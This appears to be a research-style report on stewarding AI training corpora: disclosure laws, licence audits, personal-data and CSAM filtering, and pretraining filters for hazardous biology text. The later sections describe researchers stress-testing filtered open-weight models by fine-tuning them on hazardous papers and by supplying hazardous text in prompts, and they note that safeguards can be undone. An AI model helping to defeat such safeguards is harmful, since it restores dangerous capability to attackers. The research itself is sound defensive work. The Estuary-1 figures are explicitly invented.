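A conscientious creator could answer the first two questions in a datasheet or a Data Card, but would have to add the third answer unprompted. The answers always come from the creator, owner or supplier of the data. An independent steward could write them instead, but only with access to the corpus before and after filtering.

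In *How We Process Datasets*, the AI Alliance, a group of companies and research organisations, plans to keep a raw and a filtered version of each dataset, check the data against its dataset card on arrival, and record every later change. An outsider could then compare the two versions. The planned filters cover personal data, hate speech and duplicates, but not hazardous technical content. A steward who filtered out hazardous technical content would have to keep the raw version private.

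### Missing and mistaken records

Good forms don't help if people fill them in badly. The best evidence on this comes from the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers from MIT and elsewhere. According to MIT Sloan, the group traces large training datasets to their origins and offers a tool that summarises each dataset's creators, sources, licences and allowed uses.

The first big audit by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, released in 2023, covered more than 1,800 text datasets, mostly for fine-tuning. On popular hosting sites, more than 70% of the datasets had no licence listed, and more than half of the listed licences were wrong. The correct licence was often stricter than the one on the site. By going back to the original sources, the researchers cut the share of datasets without a known licence to about 30%. This is encouraging for a steward, because it means that a patient outsider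 can repair much of the record, though not all of it.

*Consent in Crisis* (2024) examined about 14,000 web domains behind three large pretraining corpora and found that permissions change quickly. Within a year, new robots.txt restrictions had closed off about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used corpus, and over 28% of the text from its most actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4. A datasheet that described consent accurately in 2022 could have been badly out of date two years later.

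These audits covered licences and consent, so they don't measure how often statements about safety filtering are wrong. But anyone can look up a licence at the source, and if hosting sites still get it wrong this often, an untested claim such as "we removed dangerous content" deserves even less trust.

### What the law requires

California's training data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. Anyone who offers Californians a generative AI system released since January 2022 must post a high-level summary of its training data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI newsletter, 2026) goes through the law's 12 topics, which include the datasets' sources or owners, size, licences, personal information, collection dates and synthetic data. The law has no general exemption for small companies or open-weight models.

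One topic the law covers is whether the developer cleaned or processed the data, and for what purpose. A developer could probably comply by writing that it filtered web text for safety. The law doesn't require it to give the filter's threshold or estimate what the filter missed. The law sets no penalties of its own. Popular AI reports that a state legislative committee expected enforcement through California's Unfair Competition Law, and that the state's Justice Department has asked for enforcement funding.

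The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, for which the European Commission has a three-part template. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission could start enforcing it in August 2026. Older models have until August 2027 to comply.

- **General information** covers the provider, the model, and the type and size of the data. For text, the provider picks one of three size bands, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens would fall in the same band as a corpus a thousand times smaller.
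- **Data sources** covers public datasets, licensed data, crawled websites, user data and synthetic data. Providers name the largest 10% of the domains they crawled, measured by the amount of content, and smaller companies can name fewer.
- **Data processing** covers how the provider respected copyright opt-outs and what it did to avoid or remove illegal content.

The last part of the template comes closest to a safety-filtering entry, since a provider can mention blocklists or classifiers there. But it concerns illegal content, and a university's virus protocol is normally legal to publish. A provider could keep every such page and still fill in the template truthfully.

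Regulators can get more information than the public. In *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering*, Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026) write that providers describe their filtering method in documentation for the authorities under the EU's voluntary code of practice. They object that this rests on trust, since the authorities check the filtering only after someone reports or detects an infringement. They are writing about copyright, where a publisher may notice its own article in a model's output. In safety filtering, nobody has the same reason to notice and report that a virus protocol got through.

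### What developers have filed

The first Californian filings give little detail. According to Orr's *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (2026), OpenAI's statement lists publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. Rights holders can't tell from it whether their work is included. Popular AI adds that OpenAI says it began collecting data around 2018, and that xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, also names only broad groups of sources. Someone looking for the laboratory's web page in either filing would learn only that the developer used the public web.

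Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* makes similar complaints about Europe. It describes the EU summary as a neglected provision that could still do more for transparency than any earlier measure, and it blames competition and fear of liability for developers' growing secrecy.

xAI has gone further and challenged the Californian law in court. It sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, and IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* lists claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments. The company argues that California is forcing it to speak, that the law is too vague, and that making it reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property. Even a partial list of sources, it says, could show rivals what data to collect.

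California replies that the summaries are ordinary facts about a product. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general calls them "classic commercial speech" that helps consumers choose between models. Courts give governments more room to regulate that kind of speech. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a page on the free-speech group's brief in the case, argues more broadly that a few large companies control what the public can learn about these systems.

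xAI has lost so far. On 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case proceeds, because the company had not shown that it was likely to win, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on 18 November. Popular AI reports that one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by 28 November, and the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so a ruling would not settle the constitutional questions.

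The judge's question matters for safety filtering because, if courts allow only high-level summaries, a state could not easily require developers to publish thresholds and error rates. A confidential report to a steward would avoid much of the trade-secret problem, though a developer might still object to being required to write one.

The best source for comparing companies is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual score of how much developers disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. On average, companies earned 31% of the available points on how they acquire data and 15% on the properties of their training data, such as its size, its languages and whether outsiders can access it. Eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, earned no points on data properties.

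The average total score fell from 58 to about 41 in a year. Some of that drop comes from tougher scoring, since 55 of the indicators were new and the researchers made others stricter. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that participation also fell, with 30% of the companies contacted agreeing to submit reports, down from 74%. The index covers models that were current in May 2025, so it can't show whether AB 2013 has changed anything.

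IBM earned every point for data and computing resources, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. Wan and colleagues conclude that companies can choose how much to disclose, even if copyright lawsuits push them towards secrecy. IBM's score is strong evidence that a commercial developer can document its corpus.

A developer could get a perfect score on the index without reporting how well its data filters worked. The indicators on data processing cover only the methods, their purpose, and how the developer carries them out. The index does have an indicator for how well safeguards added after pretraining worked, but only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI met it.

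### Why the reasons matter

Orr thinks that more detailed summaries would not solve the problem, because knowing what is in a dataset reveals little about why someone put it there or how anyone could contest the choice. Developers build datasets by trial and error but later describe the process as a neat series of steps, which hides the points at which they could have decided differently. Orr gives the example of the large labs' own web crawlers, where outsiders don't know how the labs decide which pages to collect first. Orr (2024), an earlier study based on interviews with dataset creators, found that datasets reflect their makers' personal judgements and trade-offs.

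The criticism applies strongly to safety filtering. Whoever sets a threshold of 0.7 decides how much ordinary virology to lose in order to catch more dangerous protocols, even though the number looks like a technical setting. A virologist who wanted to challenge the decision would need to know what alternatives the steward considered. The people filling in a Data Card can record these alternatives at its third level, if they are candid.

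A defender of disclosure can accept most of this and still want the summaries. Hugging Face's *Policy Questions Blog 1* argues for a minimum standard under which developers would say which sources went into which dataset. That would not be enough for full accountability, but other forms of regulation can't work without it. Even a thin summary puts a company on record, so if a developer states that it used no personal data and someone extracts the lab manager's number from the model, a regulator can act on the false statement.

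This reply works only if a statement is specific enough to be false. "Publicly available internet sources" would be true of nearly any corpus. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes a related fallacy, in which lawmakers announce one goal and then require disclosures that can't achieve it. AB 2013 fits that description on safety filtering, though the lawmakers who wrote it mostly had other goals.

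### A filtering entry for an invented corpus

A useful datasheet entry would report the filter's rule, its measured errors and the reasons for the main choices. The corpus below, Estuary-1, and all its figures are invented.

| Item | Safety-filtering entry for Estuary-1 (invented) |
| --- | --- |
| Scope | 200 million English web pages, after deduplication. The filter did not cover another 30 million documents: scanned PDFs, computer code and text in other languages. |
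| Target | Practical methods for growing, modifying or spreading dangerous pathogens. General virology, public health advice and news stay in. |
| Rule | A list of 900 terms picked out 6 million pages. Version 2.1 of the classifier scored them, and the steward removed every page that scored above 0.70. |
| Pages removed | 100,000, or 0.05% of the pages in scope. |
| Hazardous pages missed | Outside virologists collected 500 hazardous pages that the filter's builders had never seen. The filter caught 400, a recall of 80%. |
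| Harmless pages lost | The filter wrongly removed 60 of 2,000 harmless virology pages, a false-positive rate of 3%. The virologists also read a random 1,000 of the 100,000 removed pages and judged 600 to be hazardous. |
| Expert disagreement | Two virologists judged each page separately and disagreed on 12%. A third decided those cases. |
| Reason for the threshold | A threshold of 0.50 raised recall to 88% but also raised the false-positive rate to 11%. The panel chose 0.70 by six votes to three. The minority would have accepted the loss of more virology. |
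| Withheld | The steward shows the term list and the removed pages only to approved auditors. |
| Version | The entry applies only to files that match a published digital fingerprint. Any change to the files requires a new entry. |

A reader can work out something from this that the steward did not state. If 60% of the removed pages were hazardous, the filter caught about 60,000 hazardous pages. If those were 80% of the total, the corpus originally contained

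100,000 × 0.60 ÷ 0.80 = 75,000

hazardous pages, so about 15,000 are still in it. The filter also cost the corpus about 40,000 harmless pages.

The estimate depends on the 500 test pages being typical. Experts searching for hazardous pages may well collect the most blatant ones, which a filter catches more easily, so the true number left could be higher. A proper statistical test would also give a margin of error. Still, a developer who knows that about 15,000 hazardous pages remain will plan differently than if the corpus were only described as "filtered for safety".

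The scope line matters just as much, because the filter would have examined the university's protocol as an ordinary web page, but a scanned PDF of it would have entered the corpus unexamined. An auditor with access to the files could check much of the rest of the entry by rerunning the classifier on the pages that contain the listed terms. If any of them scored above 0.70, the entry would be false.

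The entry would take a lot of work. The virologists had to judge 3,500 pages, which at five minutes a page is almost 300 hours for each of the two main readers. This seems affordable for a large corpus, given that IBM told Wan and colleagues it spent about $4 million on data processing alone for one fairly small model.

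## Removing personal data and illegal images

Curators already filter web corpora for personal data and child sexual abuse material (CSAM), so a steward could start with existing tools for both. The steward would have a much clearer basis for removing CSAM, because it is illegal in most countries and child-protection organisations share lists of known images. There is no such list of personal data to keep out of models, and people disagree about what it should include.

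### Finding personal data in text

Phone numbers are easier to find in web pages than names because they have a typical format. Curators write short search rules, called regular expressions, that find text formatted like a phone number, an email address or a payment card number. Card numbers also end in a check digit calculated from the other digits, so a filter can rule out about nine in ten random digit strings of the right length. Pattern matching misses an email address written as "name at university dot edu", and it wrongly masks some catalogue numbers that look like phone numbers.

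Names have no fixed format, so curators find them with named-entity recognition, in which a model labels the words that refer to people, places or organisations. Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft, combines this with pattern matching.

Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, ran Presidio on 12.8 million entries from a public dataset of captioned web images. It flagged names in 1.3 million captions and in the text of 3.3 million images, which other software had extracted. A filter that checked only captions would have missed most of these. But many of Presidio's detections were wrong. It mistook random strings of digits for identity or account numbers, and the researchers also had to discard names like Peter Pan and George Washington. They checked flagged items by hand before counting them, which a steward could not do for billions of documents.

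Specialised tools may do better on particular material. Ai2 lists StarPII, a model that the BigCode project trained to find personal data in computer code. But no tool of this kind solves the problem of indirect identification. The phrase "the manager of the university's only high-containment laboratory" identifies one person without giving a name or number.

### What the filters missed in CommonPool

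Hong and colleagues audited DataComp CommonPool, a table of 12.8 billion image links and captions drawn from Common Crawl's archives for 2014 to 2022. Its curators discarded images and captions that their filters marked as sexual or toxic. They also ran a face detector, and the download script blurs every detected face by default. The curators warned in their datasheet that sensitive data was still "highly likely" to be present.

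In April 2025, the researchers downloaded a random one-thousandth of the dataset with the default settings. They found credit cards with names and security codes, driving licences, passports, US social security numbers and birth certificates. Some of the documents belonged to children. One image showed a child unconscious in a hospital bed, and its caption gave the child's full name and medical condition.

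The researchers also searched for résumés by keyword. They could download 3,634 of the matching images, and 805 of these showed legible résumés or cover letters that did not look fake. For 168 of those, they found a matching person online, usually on LinkedIn. Scaling up by 1,000 gives an estimate of about 168,000 in the whole dataset (95% confidence interval 136,000 to 200,000). Of the 168 documents, 112 included a physical address, though only 11 of these were explicitly home addresses. Some also included details of other people, such as the name of the applicant's father or the birth dates of children.

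To test the blurring, Hong and colleagues ran Amazon's face detector on 100,000 random images. In 854 of them it found real human faces where CommonPool's detector had found none at all. For the whole dataset, that suggests

854 ÷ 100,000 × 12.8 billion ≈ 109 million

images with unblurred faces, with a confidence interval of 100 million to 119 million. This is a lower bound, since both detectors will have missed some faces. Most of the missed faces were tiny, so the number of people whom a stranger could recognise is probably much smaller.

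Blurring has other weaknesses. Users can switch it off, and the table lists the position of every detected face, which would help someone who wanted to extract them. Models that the curators trained on blurred images could still guess race and gender better than chance. But those models did about as well on the curators' benchmarks as models trained on unblurred images. A steward could therefore blur faces permanently with little harm to developers' models, but it would have to distribute the images themselves instead of a list of links, and that brings copyright problems.

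Photo files can also contain hidden tags that record where the photo was taken and the camera owner's name. In a sample of CommonPool images with location tags, 28.6% had precise coordinates. These tags are simple to remove because software can strip all of them without interpreting their contents.

### Masking, deleting and later requests

Once a filter has found personal data, it can mask the data or delete the whole document. Masking works for a laboratory's page but works poorly for a passport scan, because almost everything on the scan is personal and one missed field may be enough to identify the holder. Deleting the scan is safer, and a general-purpose model loses almost nothing without it.

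Hong and colleagues cite research suggesting that removing some personal data can also lead a model to memorise more of what is left. A steward that masks 95% of phone numbers should therefore test whether a trained model outputs the other 5%, rather than assume the risk has fallen by 95%.

Some people will ask for removal only after a corpus is in circulation. Hugging Face, which hosts CommonPool's table, links it to a tool for searching the dataset and requesting removal. But the tool helps only people who suspect they are in the dataset and search it. When someone found their medical records in LAION-5B, an earlier dataset of the same type, one of its creators replied that the website hosting the images was responsible.

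Removing an image from its website helps a little, because CommonPool contains only links and later downloads won't include the image. About 21% of the links in the sample no longer worked. But the captions stay in the table, earlier downloaders keep their images, and other copies may be online. The researchers traced one military document with a social security number to a social media account in the same person's name. CommonPool linked to a copy on a different site, which would have stayed online even if the person had deleted the original post.

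Removing an entry from the corpus itself has a similar limit. AmIinTheStack, another tool on Ai2's list, lets programmers check whether a large corpus of code includes their work and opt out of future versions, but copies of the old versions remain.

A steward could register everyone who receives the corpus, notify them of removals, and require them by contract to apply the removals before their next training run. It could also keep fingerprints of deleted files so that the same files don't return with the next crawl. These steps would not change models that developers had already trained.

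### Why context matters

One caption in CommonPool names a high-school student at an LGBTQ event. The student had given an interview for a news article and submitted the photo, so the information was public, probably by choice. But agreeing to appear in an article is different from agreeing to have the photo used to train an image model. Hong and colleagues draw on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's argument that privacy depends on whether information flows according to the norms of the setting it came from. A filter that detects a name and a face cannot reliably determine those norms.

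The law doesn't settle the matter either. European data protection law covers personal data even when anyone can view it online. California's law exempts much of the information that people make public themselves or that appears in widely distributed media. The lab manager's number would be covered in Europe but might not be in California.

A steward could avoid these judgements by masking every name, but that would ruin much of the corpus. Hong and colleagues found about 113,000 entries in their sample that mention celebrities, most often Donald Trump. A more workable rule would be to delete identity documents and résumés, mask contact details and account numbers, keep names in news and reference works, and act on other personal data only on request. The student's caption would then stay in the corpus until the student complained. Some people will find that unacceptable, and an independent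 panel would have to defend the rule.

Hong and colleagues still think governing a widely used dataset may be more effective than correcting every model trained on it. The audit gives them some support, because a small team found serious problems that the curators' filters had missed. Most of these problems involved items, such as passports and bank cards, that nearly everyone would agree to remove.

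### Matching images without looking at them

Illegal images leave less room for such disagreement. UK law, for example, covers indecent photographs of children, realistic computer-made equivalents, and certain other prohibited images. Some cases are still doubtful, such as a picture of someone who could be 17 or 19. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) identifies places where applying the law depends on technical judgements that current methods do not clearly provide. But a steward can rely on the decisions of trained analysts for images they have already assessed.

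Hash matching compares files by their hashes, which are short fingerprints that software calculates from each file. With a cryptographic hash such as MD5, identical files have the same fingerprint, but changing a single pixel produces a completely different one. A perceptual hash describes the broad visual pattern of an image, so a resized or compressed copy has nearly the same fingerprint as the original. PDQ, a perceptual hash from Meta, has 256 bits, and software compares two images by counting the bits that differ. Allowing more differences catches more altered copies but also produces more false matches.

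An organisation can share fingerprints of abuse images without sharing the images themselves, because a fingerprint is not a viewable picture. A UK government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), describes how border officers can use fingerprints to check a phone against a police database of millions of known files in about 15 seconds. The officer sees only an alert. The scan cannot detect a new image until someone adds it to the database.

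Few organisations may hold the images themselves. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) describes what each group can do, mainly from an American perspective. Members of the public can't lawfully have the images and can't get the fingerprints. AI developers can get fingerprints for matching but, with narrow exceptions, can't hold the images or train on them. Reporting hotlines, such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the US and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in the UK, can have both the images and the fingerprints. Only law enforcement can also generate such images to test a model.

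These restrictions protect victims, who are harmed again each time someone views the images, and limit how many other people are exposed to traumatic material. Restricting access to the fingerprints also makes it harder for offenders to check which of their files investigators know about. A steward would probably have the same limited rights as a developer unless it worked with a hotline or a legislature gave it more. It could run the matching but could not build its own collection of illegal images to test how well the matching worked.

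### The LAION-5B case

The closest precedent for a steward's check is LAION-5B, a list of more than 5.8 billion links to captioned web images. LAION, a German non-profit, built it from Common Crawl and ran its own filters for illegal material before releasing it in 2022. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen.

David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory says in Tech Policy Press' *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* that the check began with an outside complaint from someone who had spotted what looked like abuse material in the dataset and could not get anyone to act. From about September 2023, Thiel submitted links that LAION's classifier had marked as unsafe to PhotoDNA, Microsoft's perceptual matching service. The team also searched for exact copies of known files and for images that closely resembled the matches.

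According to Stanford University's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers never viewed abuse content. They reported matches to NCMEC, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) confirmed them where possible. 404 Media reports that the researchers found 3,226 suspected items and that third parties validated 1,008 of them.

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023 and urged everyone who had a copy to delete or clean it. LAION (2024) complains that it learned of the findings from Bloomberg only a day before publication, although the researchers had known for weeks or months. A steward could probably prevent such delays by giving people somewhere to send complaints and agreeing in advance how quickly it would notify a curator.

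The repair took eight months. LAION already had fingerprints of the linked images from earlier work on data poisoning, and it compared them with three lists.

| Source of the list | Fingerprints on the list | Matching links in LAION-5B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Stanford | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| Total that LAION removed | | 2,236 |

The three counts add up to 2,861, more than the 2,236 links LAION removed, so the lists presumably overlap. LAION didn't open any of the links, and it calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of them were probably dead. That is a reasonable upper bound for the images the organisations knew about in July 2024, but LAION-5B could also have contained abuse images that nobody had reported.

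The table also hints at how much exact matching misses. C3P and the IWF together account for at most 1,147 links, so at least 1,089 matched only Stanford's list. LAION looked for exact copies, whereas the Stanford team had also used PhotoDNA and searched for similar images. Some of the extra matches may have been false alarms, but a steward that used only the hotlines' exact fingerprints might have missed almost half of the links that LAION removed.

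Human Rights Watch sent LAION another 399 links to images that might reveal private information about children but were not illegal. LAION could confirm this for only some of the images, but removed every matching link to be safe. LAION had not needed to inspect the abuse images, because C3P and the IWF had already assessed them.

LAION released the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024 with about 5.5 billion links. One version also leaves out roughly 65 million images that scored very high for sexual content and had suspicious words in their captions. A stricter version leaves out about 176 million, including most adult material. Anyone with the original dataset can clean it by deleting whatever is absent from the new version. The broad removals make this safer because they hide the few illegal links among tens of millions of others.

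Thiel commended LAION for significant improvements, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. But nobody could make holders of the old dataset clean their copies. According to Stanford's summary, an open dataset is hard to clean or stop from spreading when no central authority hosts the data. A steward that checked the links before the first release would have had only one copy to fix.

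### Images that are on no list

A steward needs a classifier to find new abuse images. Until recently, outsiders knew little about how well these classifiers worked. On 16 November, OpenAI (2026) published a model card, a document describing a model's design and performance, for its new CSAM image classifier. It developed the classifier with help from NCMEC, which gave it controlled access to data from past cases.

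| Type of tool | Examples | What it can find | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact hash | MD5 and SHA-1 lists | Identical copies of known images | Any altered copy |
| Perceptual hash | PhotoDNA, PDQ | Known images, even after resizing or compression | Images that nobody has reported |
| Classifier | OpenAI's classifier, Thorn's Safer Predict, Google's Content Safety API | Possible new images | Errors, which most suppliers do not publish |

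The classifiers also differ in purpose. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* explains that Google's tool ranks images by how urgently they need human review. Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, markets Safer Predict for checking training datasets, user uploads and model outputs. OpenAI's classifier has a separate signal for images that may be AI-generated.

In a test on user-uploaded images, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). The company fal, an early partner, confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM.

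These results may not carry over to a web corpus, where abuse images are probably much rarer. LAION removed about one in every 2.6 million links. A classifier that caught all of those but also flagged 0.1% of harmless images would wrongly flag about 5.8 million, or some 2,600 for every link LAION removed. A steward could delete that many images with little loss to the dataset, but it could not sensibly have people review them. Yet organisations that want free access to OpenAI's classifier must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026).

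The model card also shows that the classifier caught about 61% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out this disparity in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*. Other suppliers publish no comparable cards, so their tools could be better or worse. A steward's certificate should give recall for each group, because a good average could hide many missed images of Black children.

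### Testing the finished model

Even if a steward removed every illegal image, a model might still be able to generate similar ones, because image models can combine things they learned separately. Kale and colleagues trained models on pictures of blond people and pictures of people wearing glasses, but none showing both. The models could still generate blond people wearing glasses. In the same way, a model might combine legal adult material with ordinary pictures of children. The stricter version of Re-LAION-5B reduces this risk by removing most adult material. But a steward who does the same is removing legal content, and can no longer justify each decision by citing a statute or a hotline's list.

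Checking whether such filtering worked requires testing the trained model. In the US, intentionally generating CSAM is illegal, even for a test, so developers test with harmless substitutes or don't test at all. Hotlines can't run the tests for them, and police, who can, may lack the money or expertise. Kale and colleagues want governments to let vetted institutions carry out limited, secure tests.

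The UK's Crime and Policing Act, which became law in April 2026, could allow this. It creates an offence of possessing or supplying an AI model made or adapted to produce child abuse images. According to the government factsheet, a testing defence lets the Secretary of State permit chosen organisations to hold such models, for example to find out what they can do. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) described the defence as also covering tests for extreme pornography and intimate images shared without consent.

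The published text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) lists the new offence as prospective, meaning it is not yet in force. The factsheet describes permission to hold models but doesn't mention collections of training images, so a British steward would probably still depend on a hotline to check its data. With the Secretary of State's permission, however, the steward might be able to test whether a model trained on its cleaned corpus could still produce abuse images.

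## Filtering hazardous technical text

No hotline keeps a list of web pages that explain how to grow a dangerous virus, so a steward would have to find them with software that estimates what each page is about, and some of the estimates will be wrong. The most detailed public test of this approach is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025), a project of EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute. It filtered biology text out of a corpus, trained models from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered versions, and then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed.

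### A word list and a classifier

The researchers used WMDP, a multiple-choice test that serves as a proxy for weapons-relevant knowledge, and 24,453 scientific papers that WMDP's creators had collected on the same biological topics. They used the filter to search for documents that resemble those papers, not for real weapons instructions.

The first stage is a blocklist. The researchers built it by running Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, on about 15,000 of the papers to extract technical terms that rarely occur in ordinary writing. They then dropped terms that were too common in general biology, which left 6,178. Documents with at least two of these terms go to the second stage, and the rest stay in the corpus. The blocklist check is a plain text search that runs on cheap processors, and it escalated 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

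The list is broad. It includes "microcephaly", a birth defect that the Zika virus can cause, and "aedes albopictus", a mosquito that can carry the virus. A news story about Zika would therefore probably go to the second stage along with the university laboratory's virus protocol.

The second stage is a classifier, a small language model that O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents. Their expert labels covered only scientific papers, but hazardous text on the web could take many other forms. So they also had a model rewrite papers as lecture transcripts, exams and articles, and used Llama to label about 75,000 web pages that the blocklist had caught. The classifier scores long documents in chunks and rejects the whole document if any chunk exceeds the threshold.

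The filter's threshold is 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it rejects documents with even slight signs of hazardous content. With a threshold of 0.5, it removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents.

Building and running both stages took 0.83% as much computation as training one model. Training takes more computation as the model grows, but filtering doesn't, so for a model ten times larger on the same corpus the figure would be under 0.1%. Computing power is therefore not a serious obstacle for a steward. Labels are a bigger obstacle because they are expensive. The WMDP Benchmark reports spending of over $200,000 on its datasets and tests.

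### What the filtered models lost

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They separately filtered the last 50 billion tokens, a richer mix with more science. In some versions they skipped the classifier and deleted everything the blocklist caught, including about 34.5 million documents from the main pretraining corpus.

The original WMDP biology test is easy to game, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing scores 25%. The researchers dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. Guessing scores 25% in this format too.

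| Filter | WMDP biology, multiple choice | WMDP biology, harder format | Average of four general tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist for the main corpus, both stages for the final mix | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

In the harder format, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On multiple choice, they kept some advantage over guessing, possibly because they could still rule out implausible options. Filtering mostly preserved general ability, though the blocklist alone lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, by 1.7 points.

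Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, so the researchers attacked their own models by training them on the WMDP papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid those safeguards, but it did not raise the filtered models' WMDP scores.

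O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much, since an attacker who can run 100 steps can easily run thousands. They expect good training data to be the attacker's main difficulty. The result may not carry over to other kinds of model, because *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that filtering can be reversed with relatively little effort in protein models. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, retested the Deep Ignorance models and dispute that missing knowledge explains their resistance. A steward should not promise that a model will resist fine-tuning just because its corpus passed a filter.

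Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using hazardous text that a user supplies. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, write 1,000 questions about biology abstracts, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Someone who finds the virus protocol elsewhere could therefore paste it into a chat and ask for help, and a model with web search could fetch it unprompted. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with such a search tool could read the page without the model. That is true, but a beginner may need the model to explain it.

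Circuit breaking, a later safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous material, did stop models from using the supplied text. Combining it with filtering gave the best overall protection, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

### A good test score and a bad filter

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe a similar experiment at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six ways to recognise hazardous documents. The method that needed the least compute counted names from a list of dangerous items. A more elaborate method compared how well two language models, one of them specialised in hazardous text, predicted a document. If the specialised model did much better, the document was probably hazardous.

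The two methods that stood out were a small model that the researchers fine-tuned on labelled examples and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model that they prompted with written rules on what to flag. Sonnet had an F1 score of 0.96 and the small model 0.94. F1 combines recall with precision (the share of flagged documents that are hazardous), and a perfect classifier scores 1.

Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the researchers had the small model select suspicious documents and Sonnet check them. This combination did worse than the small model alone. A model trained on the resulting corpus scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than one trained with no filter.

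The likely reason is that the test documents were unrealistic. The researchers had no labelled web pages, so they had Sonnet write the test documents by answering WMDP questions and ordinary science questions. Real web pages are messier than these answers. Chen and colleagues also suspect that harm is too subtle to define in a prompt and that labelled examples convey it better. Sonnet may also have had an advantage on the test because it was judging its own writing.

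A steward that picked its filter by test score could easily make the same mistake. To be reasonably sure that a filter works, the steward would have to compare models trained on the filtered and unfiltered corpora.

With the small classifier alone, accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. That sounds tiny, but guessing already scores 25%, so the unfiltered model was only 8.7 points above chance. Filtering removed 2.9 of those points:

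(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 33%

Each accuracy has a margin of ±0.4 points, so the true reduction could be from about 25% to 41%. The filter did not significantly lower scores on the tests of harmless abilities, including ordinary chemistry and biology.

The same calculation for the blocklist-only model in *Deep Ignorance* gives a 42% reduction on multiple choice. The two figures come from different questions and models, so they don't show that the blocklist was better. Anthropic's unfiltered model also scored so low on the hazardous topics that its result may be a poor guide to how filtering would affect a much stronger model.

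### Rare documents and the threshold

O'Brien and colleagues tested their blocklist on a set of documents, more than a third of which were hazardous. It caught 98% of the hazardous documents, and about half of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Hazardous documents are far rarer on the web, so a much larger share of the documents flagged there would be false positives.

Suppose a corpus has 500 million documents and 0.1% of them, or 500,000, are hazardous. A filter with 95% recall removes 475,000 of the hazardous documents and misses 25,000. If it also has a 1% false-positive rate, it removes about 5 million harmless documents. Even with these seemingly excellent rates, more than nine in ten of the documents it removes are harmless.

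Lowering the threshold catches more hazardous documents but also removes more harmless ones. The recall and false-positive rates below are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Hazardous documents left | Harmless documents removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 100,000 | 0.5 million |
| Medium | 95% | 1% | 25,000 | 5 million |
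| Low | 99% | 5% | 5,000 | 25 million |

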